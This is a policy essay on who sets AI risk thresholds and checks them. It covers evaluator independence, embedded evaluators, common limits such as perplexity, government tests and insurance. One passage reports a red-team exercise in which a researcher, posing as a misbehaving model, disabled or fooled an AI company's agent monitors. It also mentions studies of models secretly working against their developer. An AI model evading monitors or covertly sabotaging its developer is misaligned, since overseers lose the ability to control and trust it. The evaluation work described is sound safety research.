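The developer usually decides which evaluators see a model before its release and how long they get. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but did not.

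METR avoids one obvious conflict of interest by not taking payment from AI companies for its work, but it relies on them for access to unreleased models and free use of their products. It discloses that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research center with some of the companies' employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Such ties are hard to avoid because the field has only a few dozen organizations worldwide, and people qualified to evaluate models have often worked with the people who build them.

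Companies also influence what evaluators publish, and the terms differ between projects. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger of AI agents acting against the companies that use them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see unpublished evidence. METR wrote that each company could decide which of its unpublished evidence the report revealed, but that none had editorial control. It also stated that, with exceptions noted in the text, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers of a redacted report have little way to judge whether the missing evidence would change its conclusions.

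In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

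The companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who learns how a model was trained could take that knowledge to a rival. But the same details can be both trade secrets and evidence of risk. If a training method encourages a model to cheat, for example, an evaluator can't explain the danger fully without describing the method.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested whether these arrangements change what auditors report. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could lose business.

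Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. For two years, these plants had their audits on different terms:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
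- Engineers repeated about a fifth of the measurements, also chosen at random, to see whether the auditors had reported them accurately.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers measured pollution at both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers found that 59 percent did. The auditors' figures clustered just below the legal limit, as one would expect if the auditors were choosing numbers that let the plants pass.

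Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people. The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest reductions.

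This is strong evidence because the plants were chosen at random, which rules out cleaner companies volunteering for stricter audits. But the researchers introduced the main changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

AI developers could pay into a common fund that an independent body uses to assign and pay evaluators. Repeat checks might be easier than in Gujarat, because a second evaluator could run the same test on the same saved copy of a model. A chimney's emissions change from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest checker can get different readings. Random assignment would be harder with so few organizations, since a biosecurity group can't do the work of a group that studies deception.

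The auditors in Gujarat could also measure pollution in the same units as the legal limit. An AI evaluator with perfect incentives would still have to decide whether a model gives "significant" help to a novice. The Gujarat regulator could also punish plants once it had accurate reports, which gave them a reason to cut their pollution.

### Evaluators inside the companies

So far, AI companies have mainly offered to give outside evaluators more access. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that *embedded evaluators*, outsiders working inside a company, should see about as much as its own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training, read internal records and question staff, so they might be able to check compliance as well as test results.

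METR (2026) describes an earlier project that shows what this access can add. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents. Posing as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also had access to the researcher's notes and planning, they would have detected the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find the task very hard because they would have to plan under observation. An outsider with access only to the finished product could not have made either finding.

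Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group that sells Anthropic's products to other firms. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. As in the old system in Gujarat, the company being assessed chooses and pays its evaluator, but Accenture could also lose other business if its report is harsh. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

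OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
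| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

thezvi considers all four good choices but argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise of access like an employee's. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehavior that would have covered incidents like the Hugging Face attack. None of the four has the task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own framework.

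Apollo's publication terms allow OpenAI to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, but readers would not know what information was missing.

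Working inside a company can also make auditors less independent. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are no more useful than none. But he warned that auditors who work in the office and join the staff for Friday drinks will find it harder to criticize people they have befriended. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

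### A voluntary accord and the first audit laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump announced an accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. They promised, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks this promise faces no legal penalty under it.

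The word "or" in that promise matters because an auditor checks a company against a stated standard, while an evaluator may only test a model. A company could therefore plausibly claim to have kept its word by commissioning a narrow study. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and thezvi thinks this is plausibly true, even though nobody will audit OpenAI's compliance.

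State laws are beginning to go further. Illinois will require covered developers to have annual audits from 2028. California's two auditor laws provide for verifying that auditors are independent but leave hiring one optional. The two approaches would work better together, because a required audit is worth little if the developer can choose a lenient auditor, and verification only helps if developers hire the verified auditors.

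The value of an audit also depends on the standard used. If auditors check a developer only against its own framework, the developer is again safest making vague promises. The auditors in Gujarat instead checked each plant against a limit set by someone outside the plant.

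## Limits and prices set by someone other than the developer

An AI developer could be held to a limit or price set by its rivals acting together, by a government or by an insurer. These parties know different things about the risk and are open to different kinds of pressure.

| Who sets the number | What they know | Who could manipulate it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers jointly | Their own unreleased models, but little about each other's | The developers, by agreeing on a lax limit or testing leniently | Proposed |
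| A government | Secret information about threats, and what developers show it | Developers that supply the evidence, or officials who favor a company | Some legal duties depend on computing power, but limits on risk are mostly proposals |
| An insurer | Past claims, and what the applicant discloses | An applicant that hides bad news | Sold for ordinary losses |

### A common floor

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds for all developers, each of whom could adopt stricter ones. Their cyber proposal has several levels. At the lowest, a model would need stronger safeguards once it had completed all 32 steps required to take over the simulated corporate network. Testers would fix the computing allowance at 100 million tokens and choose the supporting software and the number of attempts in advance.

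They state this rule in terms of a confidence interval so that a single lucky run doesn't trigger it. But with the method they chose, any success raises the lower end of the interval above zero, so one lucky run is still enough. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would have a 40 percent chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50. Whoever picks the number of attempts therefore has much control over how strict the rule is.

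The rule is still easier to check than most of the developers' own thresholds, because outsiders can run the test. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have triggered it in April 2026. Since the leading models have already passed this step, it can no longer distinguish between them. The higher steps, which cover models that find unknown flaws by themselves and models that break into well-defended systems, now matter more.

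Checking the safeguards would be harder than checking the ability, because an auditor would need to know how often people get past a developer's identity checks, take over approved accounts or evade its monitoring. Anterola and colleagues call their floor verifiable but not yet enforceable, because no body has the power to demand such audits and punish a developer that falls short of a shared standard.

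They could not set a floor for biological weapons. No existing test combines coverage of the whole process, room for better models to score higher, and backing from several companies. No one can check an estimate against past attacks either, because sophisticated attacks have been so rare.

They describe how a floor would work if experts could supply the missing estimates. A computer would simulate many attacks, drawing each stage's chance of success from the range the experts gave. The floor would apply if the model at least doubled the overall chance of success in a tenth or more of the simulations. That increase would have to come mainly from the practical stages, such as getting materials and delivering the weapon, because models already do well at planning.

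Multiplying the probabilities of the stages can understate the danger if an attacker has several ways to complete one of them. If three independent ways of getting the materials each have a 10 percent chance of working, an attacker who can try all three has about a 27 percent chance of getting them. Experts disagree about how often attackers have such alternatives, so two honest panels could disagree about whether the same model is above the floor.

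For automated AI research, the proposed floor is progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. Anterola and colleagues looked for a level that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all implicitly accepted, and OpenAI's threshold was the hardest to reach. A developer that progressed at four times the trend for a year would gain three extra years of progress without reaching this floor.

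The choice of trend matters just as much. On the index described earlier, five times the trend is 82 points a year if the trend comes from Anthropic's older models and 218 if it comes from the company's recent ones. If a standards body kept updating the trend with the latest models, a developer could speed up steadily and stay below the floor.

### A limit based on perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior.

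*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen before. At each position the model gives a probability, *p*, to the token that actually comes next:

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens

perplexity = exp(log-perplexity)

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent. The values of −ln(p) are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. The perplexity is about 2.2, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between about 2.2 equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

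OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The last column below converts each score into the typical (geometric average) probability that the model assigned to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
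|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and hacking emerge below 0.8. Pachocki argues that better prediction has repeatedly brought abilities nobody had planned, so a developer approaching a new range should expect surprises. Such a limit could apply before anyone knows which dangerous ability to test for.

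Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. Two models with the same score could also carry very different risks if only one refuses dangerous requests or only one can use tools.

Perplexity also does not reflect improvements that developers make after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi infers that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later training and from teaching models to reason. A limit on perplexity alone would have done almost nothing to slow that progress. Scores began improving again with GPT-5.3, so the measure may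 be more useful now.

Mint's *Explained* reports one of Pachocki's own reservations, that no model can predict text perfectly and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Near that minimum, a small improvement in the score could correspond to a large gain in ability, so a developer could stay just within a limit while its models became much more capable.

Scores are also hard to compare across companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte text equally well, with −ln(p) adding up to 200 over the whole text for each. If one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their scores per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Microsoft could compare MAI-2 directly with OpenAI's models because MAI-2 uses the same tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test data. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested that other companies might report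 the score per byte, which would be 0.2 for both models in this example.

Test data is harder to standardize. A sample of code is a poor test of a model trained heavily on biology. If companies share the sample, it could leak into their training data, but if one company keeps it secret, the others have to trust that company. A developer subject to a limit would also want a worse score, and could easily make its model predict badly, for instance by giving it less of the preceding text. An outside tester would therefore need the original model and control over how the test was run.

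Business Standard reported that Pachocki named no first limit or starting date. He said that progress such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning might justify going further. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that nobody has settled how to measure that progress or who would verify it. If developers could decide for themselves that their monitoring was good enough, the common limit would have the same weakness as their own thresholds.

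OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing its scores, which show rivals how its pretraining has progressed. thezvi and Ajeya Cotra of METR want other companies to publish theirs too. That may be difficult for Anthropic, which thezvi reports is in a legally restricted period until 14 December following its share offering. Investors might also ask why the figures weren't in its prospectus.

### Lax agreements and competition law

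Developers that agree on a common limit may choose one that costs none of them much. Carmakers have done something similar. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The companies had the technology to do better, but the agreement let each avoid the expense without losing customers to a cleaner rival.

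AI developers also have different interests in where a limit is set. Suppose the limit is 0.75 on a measure that falls as models improve. A company with a model at 0.76 would soon have to stop, while one at 0.82 could keep improving and catch up. The leader would therefore prefer a lower limit, and the follower might prefer a higher one. The easiest compromise would be a limit that neither expects to reach soon.

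Including people who don't sell AI models would help, as long as they had a real vote. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found to turn international standards into specifications for practical assessments. The Linux Foundation, an established nonprofit, hosts it. A body like this could settle details such as the number of attempts in a cyber test. But if developers supply most of its money and experts, it may adopt tests they already pass.

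Competition law creates a different problem for a strict agreement between developers. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise not to build better models would limit what customers could buy. Good intentions might not be a sufficient defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Developers usually take less legal risk when they agree on how to measure models than when they agree on when to stop developing them.

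Developers may lawfully ask a government to impose a common limit, and a legal requirement would remove much of the risk of a competition case against them. Altman has instead linked Pachocki's proposal to the White House accord of September 2026, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't provide the same protection.

### Government limits and secret tests

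Governments already set some numbers, such as California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations, but that one doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be.

The US government has influenced releases less formally. Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI showed the government what the model could do. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI said such restricted access shouldn't become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and people defending computer systems. OpenAI was also working with the administration on a framework under a cybersecurity executive order and a repeatable process for later releases.

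An informal request can protect the public quickly, but outsiders can't tell which result prompted it or whether a competitor would get the same treatment. A published rule would make both easier to see.

The choice is harder if officials test models against a classified benchmark. A government may know about weaknesses in power grids or military networks that it can't describe without helping attackers. Developers also can't train a model to pass a test they haven't seen. But if the government announces only that a model passed, the public can't tell whether the test was strict or lenient. Officials could quietly ease the standard for a favored company or tighten it for one that had criticized them.

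A government could publish some information without exposing the test, such as how many tasks it used, how much computing power it allowed and how often the test missed models already known to be dangerous. It could also release old tasks once the weaknesses had been fixed, and let a few outsiders with security clearance inspect the rest. These measures would make a change in the standard harder to hide, although the public still couldn't repeat the test.

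Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, consider limits on automated AI research. They would define in advance when such research is likely to pose severe risks. If a developer crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that the benefits of these limits would outweigh the harm, partly because a badly designed regulator could concentrate power in a few companies. For now they mainly recommend gathering information and building the government's expertise.

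Legislators can write a threshold and still leave the developer to decide whether a model has crossed it. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research. The developer would usually be the only one to see this happen, and would have to decide whether the acceleration was material.

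### Minimum shares and a monthly risk ceiling

The AI Futures Project has proposed controls on how developers use computing power and how much risk they take. According to Gan's summary, the plan includes minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, restrictions on the model a developer uses for research, and a monthly ceiling on risk. The group's *AI 2040: Plan A* also calls for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause, according to Semafor, whose writer compared the plan's hopes for world leaders to a fairy tale.

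Requiring a developer to reserve minimum shares of its compute for customers and for safety research would also limit how much it could use to make models more capable. With hypothetical minimums of 40 percent for customers and 20 percent for safety research, at most 40 percent would remain for capability research. The rule would slow capability research even if the extra safety research discovered nothing. A minimum for safety alone would do less to slow it, because a developer could take the compute from customers instead.

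Inspectors could check part of this. Gan cites research showing that chips are easy to detect and count, that monitoring them can verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell training from *inference*, which is running a finished model. This doesn't fully separate computing for customers from computing for research, since AI agents doing research also run finished models. Inspectors would therefore need customer bills as well. Telling safety research from capability research is harder still, for the reasons given earlier, but the transparency requirement should help because outside researchers could read the work.

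A monthly risk ceiling would limit the danger itself, but nobody can observe that danger directly, so someone would have to estimate it. A developer making the estimate would face the same temptation as the banks that modeled their own risk.

The choice of a monthly figure also matters because small monthly risks add up. A ceiling of 1 percent a month would allow a total risk of about 16.5 percent over 18 months. By comparison, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe in the scenario Gan uses averages about 7.4 percent a month.

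Gan divides the danger into two parts. Some comes from each gain in capability, however long the gain takes, and some comes from each month that a dangerous model is in use. A developer could meet a monthly ceiling by spreading the same gains over more time. Suppose the gains carry a total risk of about 12 percent and each month of use adds 0.1 percentage points:

| | 6 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|
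| Risk from the gains in capability | 12% | 12% |
| Risk from months of use | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Approximate total | 12.6% | 14.4% |
| Average per month | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Only the slower plan meets a ceiling of 1 percent risk a month, but its total risk is higher. It becomes the safer plan if researchers use the extra 18 months to learn how to reduce the danger. The minimum share for safety research is important to the ceiling because it makes that learning more likely. A ceiling on total risk would also reveal the difference between the two plans.

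### Insurance as a price of risk

An insurance premium could come closer to an arm's-length price than any of these limits. The insurer loses money if it charges too little for a risk, and the developer can switch to another insurer if the premium is too high. An insurer can also refuse cover until it has seen test results, or offer a discount for better safeguards. A developer that had to buy insurance before each release would face a price for its risk that it hadn't chosen.

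Munich Re, a German insurance group, has insured companies since 2018 against losses from AI systems that perform worse than promised. General liability policies may also cover harm involving AI, but that protection is becoming less certain. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that excludes a risk shows that it doesn't want to cover that risk under the policy's terms, but it doesn't set a price for the risk.

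The price of insurance reflects catastrophic risk poorly because an insurer pays only up to a limit. Suppose a policy covers up to $500 million a year, and the developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a $200 million loss and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The insurer would cover the whole of the smaller loss but only $500 million of the catastrophe.

| | Expected harm | Expected payout |
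|---|---|---|
| Original model | $102 million | $2.05 million |
| Catastrophe made ten times less likely | $12 million | $2.005 million |

The safer model reduces expected harm by 88 percent but reduces the expected payout by only about 2 percent, so its developer would get almost no discount. The insurer would have a much stronger reason to reward safeguards against the ordinary $200 million loss, so insurance could make chatbots more reliable while doing little about biological weapons.

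Insurers also have little history to work from. Ten years without a catastrophe would still be consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with an annual chance as high as 26 percent. For a policy that pays $1 billion, the premium could then be anywhere from almost nothing to about $260 million before costs. An insurer would have to rely on expert opinion and the developer's own information, and a developer that knew of a serious fault would be the most eager to buy cover. Many customers also use the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

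Courts can set a price after harm occurs by making the developer pay the victims. This gives the developer a reason to act on what it knows about the risk, even if no regulator knows it. But a company can't pay more than it has. A developer with $100 billion in assets that caused $1 trillion in damage would bear at most a tenth of the loss, so it would have less reason to reduce the risk, as in the earlier budget model. Victims must also prove what caused the harm, which could be difficult if an attacker used several models.

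In the American nuclear industry, each operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance for a site, and if an accident costs more, all operators contribute to a shared pool. The insurance and the pool together provide roughly $16 billion. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to watch each other's safety, since each would pay for the others' accidents. But a pool of that size would cover only a small part of a $1 trillion loss. The law also limits how much nuclear operators owe, so the public bears losses above that limit.

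### The case for leaving thresholds with developers

Developers know more about their models than anyone who might set limits in their place. They see how a model behaves during training, which safeguards it gets around and which test results look wrong. An official who sees a summary a few weeks before release could easily set a limit on the wrong ability. A mistake in a common rule would also affect every company at once, whereas different companies' thresholds might catch different dangers.

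Fixed rules also become outdated quickly. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25, well below the threshold in California's law. A perplexity limit would account for that improvement because it measures the result of training, but it would not capture the next advance in reasoning. Legislators may need years to update a limit, much longer than the weeks it can take developers to rewrite their own thresholds.

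These are good reasons to involve developers in writing the limits, but they don't require giving developers the final decision. Drug companies know their products better than the US Food and Drug Administration does. They design and pay for most of the trials, but the agency decides whether the results justify selling the drug. Similarly, an AI developer could propose a threshold and the tests for it, and a regulator could accept or reject them before the results are in.

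The regulator could also let a developer tighten a threshold immediately but require 60 days' notice and new evidence before loosening one. If the old threshold was too strict, the delay would cost the company two months of sales and keep a useful model from its customers. The regulator would need enough expertise to judge the evidence, and many people with that expertise work for the developers.
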